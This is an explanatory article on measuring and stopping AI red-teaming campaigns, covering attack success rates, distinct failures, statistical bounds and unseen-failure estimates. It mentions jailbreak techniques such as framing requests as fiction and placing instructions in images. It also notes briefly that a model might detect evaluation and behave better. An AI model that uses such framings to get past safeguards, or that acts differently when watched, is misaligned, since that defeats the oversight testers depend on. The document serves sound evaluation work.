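# Failure yield per query and when to stop red teaming AI systems

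## What red teaming counts and why stopping is hard

Red teaming an AI system means trying to make it fail before other people do. Testers act as attackers, or as ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, and record what goes wrong. For example, a chatbot might explain how to commit a crime, or an email assistant might obey an instruction hidden in a message and send private data to a stranger. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team played the enemy, and it came to AI through computer security. The official US definition, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, is "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

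Large developers now routinely red team their systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. It distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark tests every system on the same fixed list of items, which makes systems easy to compare but covers only the harms that somebody has already thought of. Red teamers can look for harms that nobody has listed, so their search, unlike a benchmark, has no set end.

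### Campaigns, queries and judges

A campaign is one red-teaming effort from start to finish. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs one with outside experts. Staff decide which areas need testing and who should test them, choose the version of the system testers will use, and provide an interface and instructions. Afterwards, staff sort the findings and turn some into automated tests. The choice of version limits any later claim, because the company may change the model or add filters after testing.

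The basic unit of a campaign is the query, which is one input sent to the system under test, together with the response it produces. People, programs or both can write the queries. In the mixed campaigns that Ahmad and colleagues describe, people write a first set of prompts and a model produces many more like them.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole loop. A challenger model writes a test, the target model answers it, and a judge model decides whether the answer is a failure and how serious it is. The program stores the verdict and uses it to choose the next risk area, favouring areas where the target has failed often and areas that have hardly been tested. In one run of 99 queries, the first 12 covered one risk area each and found no failures. The first weakness appeared at query 13, and 58 of the 87 queries after the first 12 went to the two weakest areas.

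Every failure count in a red-teaming campaign depends on the judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or a language model. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automated judges. All eight agreed that 918 were harmless and that 10 were failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had marked as failures. On the responses of one model, Llama-3, one judge found a failure rate of 1.9% and another found 7.7%. Some of the disagreement came from error and some from different definitions of harm. For example, when asked for fake news, a model wrote a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases counts that response as a failure, while a person may see no harm in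 it.

The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are only a reference point. The spread among the judges is still a reason for caution when counting new failures, because when real failures are rare, a false alarm that resembles nothing else gets counted as a new one.

### Success rate, distinct failures and yield

Testers can sum up a campaign with three numbers, which readers often confuse.

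The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test items, on which the system fails. The two shares are the same only if each item gets one attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually count goals reached, such as getting help with a phishing website, rather than attacks that worked. If testers allow up to N attempts per item and count the item once any attempt works, the rate is called ASR@N, and it rises with N. Suppose a query has an elicitation probability of 1%, meaning that each fresh response to it has a 1% chance of showing the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one failure in N attempts is then 1 − (1 − 0.01)^N, which reaches 98% at N = 392.

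That N comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. One attack method scored 89% with 392 responses per item, and the other scored 31% with one response per item. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret until the tester names the trial unit, which is the prompt, response or whole campaign that counts as one independent test.

A distinct failure is a class of failing responses that testers treat as one weakness, however often it appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that reads both text and images. It usually refused to produce illegal content when they typed the request, but often complied when they laid the instructions over a picture. A hundred such pictures could produce a hundred failing responses and still count as one distinct failure, though testers disagree about how finely to divide such cases.

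Yield per query is the number of new distinct failures found per additional query. A repeat of a known failure counts toward the success rate but not the yield.

The numbers can differ widely. Suppose testers A and B each send 100 queries to the same chatbot. Tester A soon notices that the chatbot gives a forbidden answer if the user presents the request as a scene from a novel, and spends the remaining queries rewriting that scene. Tester B tries a different idea with each query.

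| | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100 | 100 |
| Failing responses | 80 | 10 |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 10% |
| Distinct failures | 1 | 9 |
| Average yield per query | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Tester A has shown that one weakness can be exploited reliably, which the developer will want to know. But Tester A's yield was zero after the first success.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained a language model to write attacks and rewarded it only for success. Across three runs, the share of 26 harmful requests on which its first attempt worked rose from 0–4% to 58–81%. Meanwhile, attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% to 63% of the successful training attacks. The attacks written for any one request also became more alike, losing more than a third of their original spread.

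Tava measured the similarity of texts, not the number of distinct failures, so the result shows narrower attacks but not necessarily fewer weaknesses. By the end, the trained attacker could get a harmful answer to each of the 26 requests within eight attempts. If each request counts as a separate failure, the attacker had found more failures.

A high success rate can also come with a wide variety of failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) used an automated search to find errors in a range of language models, and the models with higher error rates also had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864. However, this result compares different models, and a weaker model would be expected to break in more ways, whereas Tava followed an attacker as it improved. Readers cannot tell from the success rate alone whether a campaign found varied failures or similar ones, yet it is the figure that researchers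 usually publish. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 used an attack success rate and 11 evaluated the diversity of attacks.

The rate also depends heavily on who is testing. Zhang and colleagues kept one target fixed and paired seven challengers with seven judges. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% depending on the pair. They caution that such figures describe what a search found, not how often the system fails in real use.

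### A campaign of 1,000 queries

A hypothetical campaign has a budget of 1,000 queries, the same as Zhang and colleagues' runs on their text-only targets. It produces 60 failing responses, which the testers sort into 20 distinct failures.

| Times seen | Distinct failures | Failing responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 |
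| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 60 |

The attack success rate is 6%. The average yield is 0.02, or one new failure for every 50 queries. The five most common failures account for 34 of the 60 failing responses. The testers saw eight failures exactly once (singletons) and four exactly twice (doubletons). Some estimates of what the campaign missed use these two counts.

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct failures found against queries, hours or money spent. The table doesn't give the order in which the failures appeared, but averaging over every possible order gives a typical curve. It rises steeply to about 10 distinct failures after 250 queries, then more slowly to about 15 at the halfway mark, about 18 after 750 queries, and 20 at the end, where it is still rising slightly.

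On the same average, each quarter of the campaign contains 15 failing responses, so the success rate stays at 6% throughout. About 10 of those 15 are new to the testers in the first quarter, but only about two are in the last. The yield therefore falls by roughly three-quarters, which someone watching only the success rate would not see.

### The decision to stop

At query 1,000, the budget has run out and the curve is nearly flat. Someone now has to describe the residual risk, the risk of failure that remains after testing ends, perhaps because the company wants to release the product. Ideally, the stopping rule, a stated condition for ending testing, would support some claim about that risk. "Stop at 1,000 queries" is a stopping rule, but it doesn't support any such claim by itself.

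A curve can flatten because few failures are left or because the testers have run out of ideas. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared several ways of testing one model over 20 hours. The curves for the older methods rose early and levelled off, while the curve for their own program kept climbing. With equal query budgets, human experts found 12 distinct failures and the program found 47. The researchers scored the findings with their own rubric, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. Even so, the older methods levelled off because of their own limits, while many failures remained in the model.

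The program also had diminishing returns. It found 47 failures with a cap of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a cap of 2,000, and 52 with no cap. These were separate runs, so a difference of two or three could be chance. If the figures are roughly right, a team that stopped at 1,000 would have saved a great deal of money and missed about five failures, but it couldn't have known from the count alone whether they were trivial or serious.

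A steady failure rate can mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that the average failure rate in one set of runs barely moved between 225 and 285 cases, from 57.73% to 57.83%. The rate is a stable measurement of that search, but a program that hit the same weakness repeatedly would produce an equally steady rate.

Early success is another such sign. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attack that refines its prompts step by step succeeded 477 times against the language model Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step. By the third step there was much less to gain. This is a good reason to stop refining each attack early, but the figures don't show how many different weaknesses were behind the 477 successes or how many the attack never touched.

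Researchers and testers have offered five answers to the question of what a finite budget can show:

- After a clean result, a test in which no failure was observed, a tester can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of independent trials.
- The failures already found, and above all the numbers of singletons and doubletons, allow an estimate of how many classes remain and of the missing mass, the probability that the next query reveals a class not yet seen.
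- By measuring elicitation probabilities, including very small ones, testers can forecast the rare failures that will appear when the system handles far more queries than any test could contain.
- Developers should state safety as the effort, in queries, hours or money, that somebody needs to cause a failure.
- Testing can reveal failures but never show their absence, and since the work is never complete, as Bullwinkel and colleagues also maintain, a campaign should stop when further searching costs more than it is worth.

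## The view that a clean test supports a calculable bound

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 prompts to a chatbot and a judge finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, but is very unlikely to be 5%, because at that rate the developer would expect about 50 failures. A calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result. On this view, testers should report that rate instead of "no failures found", and use the same calculation beforehand to decide how many queries they need.

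### Queries as independent trials

The calculation rests on two assumptions: every trial has the same probability of failure, p, and the outcome of one trial doesn't affect another.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some experts once rejected the use of probability for software altogether, because a program that fails on a certain input will fail every time it gets that input. The usual answer is that the uncertainty lies in which input comes next. If a tester draws prompts at random from a large pool, p is the share of the pool that makes the system fail, and the random selection makes the draws independent. A language model may also respond differently to the same prompt, in which case p averages over the responses as well. Opening a new conversation for each prompt keeps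 earlier exchanges from affecting later ones.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, make a similar argument about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They call independence an idealisation, but a reasonable one, because emergencies are far apart and the system probably keeps no memory of the last one after a restart.

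The main advantage of this approach is that testers don't need to know how the system works or what kinds of failure it has. One figure covers every kind of failure, including kinds nobody has thought of, as long as the pool contains prompts that trigger them and the judge recognises them. The figure applies only to that pool, and real users may send quite different prompts.

### The rule of three

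If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the upper limit at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The limit is therefore close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a complication rate of zero to mean that an operation carries no risk. The paper advises using the rule when there are more than 30 patients.

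| Clean trials | Rule of three | Exact limit | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.577% | 0.574% | 1 in 174 |
| 1,000 | 0.300% | 0.299% | 1 in 334 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 1 in 33,381 |

The first row matches AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

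The limit also depends on what share of real failures the judge detects. If it detects only half, 1,000 clean trials support a limit of about 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

The same reasoning works when some trials fail. For k failures, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. In 1,000 trials, this limit rises from 0.30% with no failures to 0.47% with one, 0.63% with two and 1.05% with five. A tester who also wants a lower limit finds the rate at which k or more failures would be equally unlikely, usually with a 2.5% chance on each side instead of 5%. This gives the Clopper–Pearson interval.

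*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this interval to responses sampled from language models and points out that the lower limit is often zero, because seeing a rare failure takes a vast number of samples. A clean result is therefore consistent both with a model that fails once in a million queries and with one that never fails.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

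An upper limit doesn't say how far a clean result should shift anyone's opinion of the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, addresses this by comparing two hypotheses. In the main examples, the model either has an elevated failure rate p or an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

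[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

A ratio of 1 means that the result doesn't help us choose between the two hypotheses. With 520 clean prompts and an elevated rate of 1 in 100, the ratio is about 0.07, so someone who began with even odds should now put the chance of the elevated rate at about 7%. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to about 44%.

Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ:

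n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)], or roughly −2 ln τ / p

Kaur also uses a simpler standard, the chance of false certification. This is the probability that a model with failure rate p passes all n trials, which is (1 − p)^n. The table gives the number of clean trials each claim needs.

| Claim | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
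| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

When failures are ten times rarer, a tester needs about ten times as many trials. A clean run of AdvBench's 520 prompts supports the first three claims for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none of them for a rate of 1 in 10,000, because a model that fails that rarely would pass every prompt about 95% of the time.

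A developer can choose τ by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the odds before testing are even. The ratio then has to fall to 1 in 100, so the developer uses the bottom row. Under this stopping rule, the developer chooses the rate that matters, looks up the number of trials, and stops after that many if all of them are clean.

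For rare harms, the rule may require more trials than developers can run. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative ceiling. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, no clean result within that ceiling can halve the odds. Kaur advises developers in that position to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

These sample sizes depend on the developer's choices. Nobody has measured the true rate for most rare harms, so the developer has to assume p. A stricter judge will count more responses as failures, which raises p and reduces the number of trials needed. Setting the acceptable rate at a tenth of the elevated one instead of half also reduces the 4,602 trials in the table to about 2,560.

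Kaur also works out when a single failure would be stronger evidence than a clean result. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at an elevated rate of 1.33 in 1,000. The failure is stronger at lower rates and the clean result at higher ones. At 1 in 10,000, the failure carries about 26 times as much evidence, measured in bits.

If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, the tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts. Seeing only one therefore favours the lower rate, though less strongly than seeing none. One failure in 520 prompts counts against the model only if the elevated rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000.

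Testers who reproduce a failure also learn that the model is capable of that behaviour, but a clean result gives them almost no evidence about whether it is, however many prompts it covers.

### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

The sample sizes above assume that testers choose their prompts in advance, but many red teamers use each response to decide what to try next.

Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 such prompts has run one trial, not 100. Later prompts depend on earlier responses, so they are not independent and don't share one probability of failure. A second trial would require restarting the whole procedure with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over from the first. Counting the prompts separately would make the sample look 100 times larger than it is.

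The bound is much higher when each campaign, rather than each prompt, counts as one trial. With one clean campaign, n is 1 and the formula gives an upper limit of 95%. With five clean campaigns, the limit is 45%. This limit applies to the chance that a campaign of this kind finds a failure, not to the share of prompts that cause one.

One clean campaign can still be good evidence if the campaign would probably have exposed an unsafe model. Suppose that a campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that at an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 2/3, and five clean campaigns together are weaker evidence than one was before. A high attack success rate therefore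 doesn't guarantee that a clean result is strong evidence.

The percentages in this example are invented. To get real ones, testers need to measure how often their procedure brings out the harmful behaviour in a positive control, a model they know is capable of it. They also need to know how often the procedure finds a failure in an acceptable model, which is harder. If the model under test can tell when it is being evaluated and behaves better as a result, the control will make the procedure look more sensitive than it is.

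### Clustered prompts

Prompts that testers choose in advance may not be independent either. A test set might contain ten rewordings of the same request. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others, so refusing all ten is weaker evidence than refusing ten unrelated requests.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation within families. If ρ is 0, prompts in the same family behave no more alike than prompts from different families, and if ρ is 1, they all pass or fail together. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

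Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of ten, with ρ at 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, the effective sample is about 274, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 1.1% instead of 0.58%. With families of 25 and the same ρ, the effective sample is about 153 and the limit is about 2%. If families of ten always pass or fail together, there are only 52 independent trials and the limit is nearly 6%.

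Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Either way, the tester needs a value for ρ, which a clean result can't supply because every family has behaved identically. The value has to come from tests in which some prompts failed, perhaps on a similar model, or from a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. In one of the four cases, about half of the responses were. Readers therefore can't work out the failure rate per response, which is what matters to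 users.

### Testing again after a failure

A stopping rule also has to cover tests that aren't clean. Reliability engineers worked on this problem long before language models existed.

Littlewood and Wright describe a utility company that wanted to show that a reactor's protection system would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. A demand is a situation in which the system must shut the reactor down, and the company had a simulator that could produce realistic ones. A run of 4,603 demands without a failure would support the claim with 99% confidence. (A Bayesian version that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely requires 4,602.) If the system failed during the test, engineers would have to find and fix the fault, and the regulator would have to decide how much more testing to require.

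One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the failure, though it sounds cautious because the system gets no credit for the demands it handled before failing. If the company could retake the test as often as it liked, the system would eventually pass even if nobody fixed its faults. An early failure may also be a sign of poor design or workmanship.

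Littlewood and Wright propose keeping the failure in the record and assuming the repair made no difference to reliability. They work out two versions of the rule. One requires 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the other requires a 99% chance that the system will handle its next 46 demands without failing. Both start with the same test but differ in how they treat failures.

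| Failures so far | Total demands needed, rate below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands needed, next 46 clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the first version, if the system fails on demand 1,000, the repaired system has to handle another 5,635 demands without failing. If it fails on the last demand, the repaired system has to handle only 2,033 more, which is a shorter test than the original. Under the second version, the next test is always longer than the first. Even after a failure on the last demand, it is 4,627 demands long.

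Littlewood and Wright prefer the second version for safety-critical systems. Being 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and the first version takes no account of how much higher it could be.

They admit that neither version allows for a repair that makes the system worse. This omission matters more for language models, since retraining a model to remove one failure can change its responses to unrelated prompts. The failing prompts also stop being a fair sample once the developer has trained on them. A cautious developer would draw new prompts and treat the figures in the table as a minimum.

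### Failures too rare to test for

Some industries need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait about 114 years.

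Fixing faults and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't make the method practical. For one experimental program, the extrapolation suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, they would therefore need to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

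They also show that returns diminish when engineers fix faults as they go. In tests of one command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose from about 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. The expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first.

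*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the engineering safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs but that engineers can test quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, 16 days of testing would be enough to reach their target. Chatbots fit this exception only in part, because developers can run many copies cheaply but a popular service handles many queries. If it handles a million a day, then by the rule of three the developer needs 3 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that it will average less than one failure a day. For less than one failure a year, the developer needs about 1.1 billion, and a person or an automated grader has to judge every response.

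### Adding evidence from outside the test

One objection to the rule of three is that it ignores what the tester already knew. A developer may have years of data on earlier versions of a model, or know that similar models rarely fail in a certain way. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that analysts should include such knowledge, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Cautious limits can also mislead when people use them in further calculations.

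*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* likewise warns that the pessimism builds up when analysts combine several limits. Suppose a developer tests ten kinds of harm with 1,000 separate prompts each, finds no failures, and adds the ten limits to get 3%. If every failure rate were at its limit, the chance of ten clean results would be about one in ten trillion.

However, prior knowledge can determine the answer. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, observers want an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but they will test it for only 1,000 hours. They need to have almost that much confidence in the system before testing begins.

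Conservative Bayesian methods are a compromise. The expert states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the calculation then assumes the worst case that fits them. Bishop and colleagues take an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. The worst case is that the rate is exactly 1 in 2,000 if the expert is right, and that the system always fails if the expert is wrong. With x as the doubt and y as the claimed rate, the chance of failure on the next demand is:

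x + y − xy = 0.01 + 0.0005 − 0.000005 = 0.010495

After 50 clean demands, the worst case falls to 0.000573. Someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would need more than 1,700 clean demands to reach the same figure. The difference comes entirely from the expert's opinion. If the expert is only 90% sure, the worst case after 50 clean demands is 0.001278.

No amount of clean testing can bring the worst case below the original claim of 0.0005 unless the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a very simple design and formal proofs could justify such a belief. That argument would be hard to make for a large language model.

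Conservative methods can also require much more testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) return to the target of a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will be clean. Under Littlewood and Wright's starting assumption that all failure rates are equally likely, meeting that target takes 4,602 clean demands. Salako and Muhammad keep only a few of the probabilities implied by that assumption and take the worst case for the rest, which in one version raises the requirement to 46,861. For some sets of prior beliefs, no amount of clean testing after a single failure is enough.

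Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that when the calculation allows for correlated results, a growing run of clean tests eventually lowers an assessor's confidence in the system if that confidence was too low to begin with. This can happen because an unbroken run of successes could come from a reliable system or from one whose successes and failures come in long streaks. In some cases a few failures would have left the assessor more confident than none. A developer who can't defend the assumption of independent trials therefore can't count on more queries to make up for it.

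## The view that failures already found show how many remain

The rule of three and the Clopper–Pearson interval use only the number of trials and the number of failures, so they give the same result whether 60 failing responses come from one weakness seen 60 times or 60 weaknesses seen once each. In the first case, the testers have probably found most of what their method can find. In the second, the next failure will probably reveal another new weakness. On this view, testers should record how often they see each weakness and use those counts to estimate what they have missed.

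### Corbet's butterflies

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates this question from two others that people confuse with it. One is the chance that the next butterfly caught will belong to a new species, which is called the missing mass. The other is how many species exist in total, the number an endless trip would find. Corbet's question lies between the two because it concerns a trip that catches many butterflies but has a finite length.

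A chatbot may have thousands of undiscovered failures, each so rare that the next query will almost certainly show none of them.

The basic estimates for all three questions, like the rule of three, assume that queries are independent and that failure probabilities stay the same. Adaptive testing violates these assumptions. The estimates also depend on how testers decide whether two failures are distinct.

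### The chance that the next query shows something new

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known estimate of the missing mass in 1953. He gave most of the credit to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

One way to justify it is to imagine that a query picked at random from the 1,000 in the hypothetical campaign had come last. It would have shown the testers a new failure only if no other query had shown the same one, which is true of the eight singletons. The chance is therefore 8 in 1,000. Independent queries could have come in any order, so this is also a fair estimate of the chance that the last query in a campaign of this length finds something new. The chance for query 1,001 is almost the same:

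missing mass ≈ f₁/n = 8/1,000 = 0.8%

Here f₁ is the number of singletons and n is the number of queries. A failure with probability p appears exactly once in n queries with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), the probability that the failure is absent from n − 1 queries and appears in the next. Summing over all failure classes gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 queries, an identity that *Forking* (2026) also sets out. Since the expected missing mass can only fall as testing continues, f₁/n is too high on average, but by no more than 1/n.

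The count n includes the 940 harmless responses because the question is about the next query. To estimate the chance that the next *failing response* belongs to a new class, the tester divides by 60 instead, which gives 13%.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* tests the estimate on recorded conversations. Of the first 100,000 words, 2,748 occurred exactly once, so the estimate was that about one in 36 of the words that followed would be new. In the next 100,000 words, one in 40 was new. Over the whole collection of 23.7 million words, the estimate was slightly too low, by an average of about 14 new words per 100,000.

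With only eight singletons, the estimate is much less certain. A standard large-sample approximation puts its standard error at about 0.4 percentage points, half the estimate. Guarantees that hold for any population are far weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites one that puts the missing mass within about 16 percentage points of the estimate, for 1,000 queries at 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to 0.8 points would take about 400,000 queries.

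To use the estimate as a stopping rule, the tester chooses an acceptable missing mass in advance and stops when f₁/n falls below it. Here the estimate is about 0.8%, so with a limit of 0.5% the campaign has to continue. At this rate, the tester can expect to run about 125 queries for each new failure.

The rule can stop a campaign much too early. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns of the same problem with a similar rule for restarting a clustering algorithm. At a 6% failure rate, a team has a 29% chance of seeing no failures in its first 20 queries. With no singletons, the estimate would be zero and the team would stop under the rule. A sensible version of the rule sets a minimum number of queries and uses the rule of three when there are no singletons.

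### How many distinct failures there are

In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao showed how to estimate the number of missing classes from singletons and doubletons. Suppose that all the rare failures are equally likely, and that each appears λ times on average in a campaign of this length. Probability theory then fixes the ratios between the groups: there should be λ singletons for every unseen failure, and λ/2 doubletons for every singleton. The campaign had eight singletons and four doubletons, so λ is 1, and there should be as many unseen failures as singletons. In general:

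total ≈ S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 20 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 28

S is the number of distinct failures found and f₂ is the number of doubletons. Ecologists call this estimate Chao1.

Apart from sampling error, Chao1 is a lower bound on the total number of failures, because rare failures are seldom equally likely and any inequality among them makes the true total higher than the estimate. Suppose the chatbot had another 100 failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance per query. In 1,000 queries, they would together add about 0.1 singletons, so the estimate would hardly change while the true total more than quadrupled. The missing mass is less affected, because the 100 extra failures would add only 0.01 percentage points to it.

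An example in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) shows the same contrast. A language model's 15 responses to a question fell into six meanings, of which three appeared once and two appeared twice. The researchers assumed 21 more meanings, each with a 1% chance of appearing in a response. The three singletons give an estimated missing mass of 20%, close to the assumed 21%, but Chao1 gives a total of about eight meanings instead of 27.

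The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the testers had seen one of the four doubletons only once, Chao1 would rise from 28 to 33.5. If one of the eight singletons were a false alarm by the judge, removing it would lower the estimate to about 25.

Testers can use the estimated total as a stopping rule by stopping once they have found a set percentage of it, such as 95%. The hypothetical campaign has reached 71%. The estimated total tends to be too low, so the percentage tends to be too high, and a team that follows this rule is more likely to stop too soon than too late.

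### How many more the next queries will find

The two estimates together give a forecast. If eight failures are missing and share a missing mass of 0.8%, each has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in any one query. Its chance of appearing at least once in the next 1,000 is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000, or about 63%. The testers should therefore expect 63% of the eight, which is about five new failures. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the general formula for m further tests:

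new failures ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))^m]

where f₀ is the estimated number of missing failures. A companion formula forecasts the missing mass, which should fall from 0.8% to about 0.3% after another 1,000 queries. Getting it down to 0.1% should take about 2,080.

Under the stopping rule that follows from this, the team decides how many new failures would justify another 1,000 queries and stops when the forecast falls below that number. Here the forecast is about five new failures in the second 1,000 queries and about two in the third. A team that wants at least three per 1,000 would plan to stop at 2,000 queries and recalculate when it gets there.

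### Fuzzing as species discovery

Software testers have used these methods in fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each input as a captured animal and the program's behaviour on that input as its species. In the main experiments, an input's species was the path it took through the program's code, and a path that ended in a crash counted as a separate species.

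Counting paths as species gives an estimate even when testing finds no failures. A fuzzer that finds no crashes has no kinds of crash seen exactly once, but it has found thousands of paths, many of them only once. Any new kind of crash would also be a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of crash. Someone testing a chatbot could get a similar limit by sorting all its responses into classes, including the harmless ones. The limit would be well above the actual chance of a new kind of failure if most new classes were harmless.

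Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images, and found no crashes. The estimated totals for the first two columns below follow from the published counts.

| | 12 hours | 24 hours | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million | 973 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 | 5,392 |
| Singletons | 447 | 95 | |
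| Doubletons | 70 | 42 | |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in 1 million | 8 in 10 million | |
| Estimated total paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 | 5,408 |

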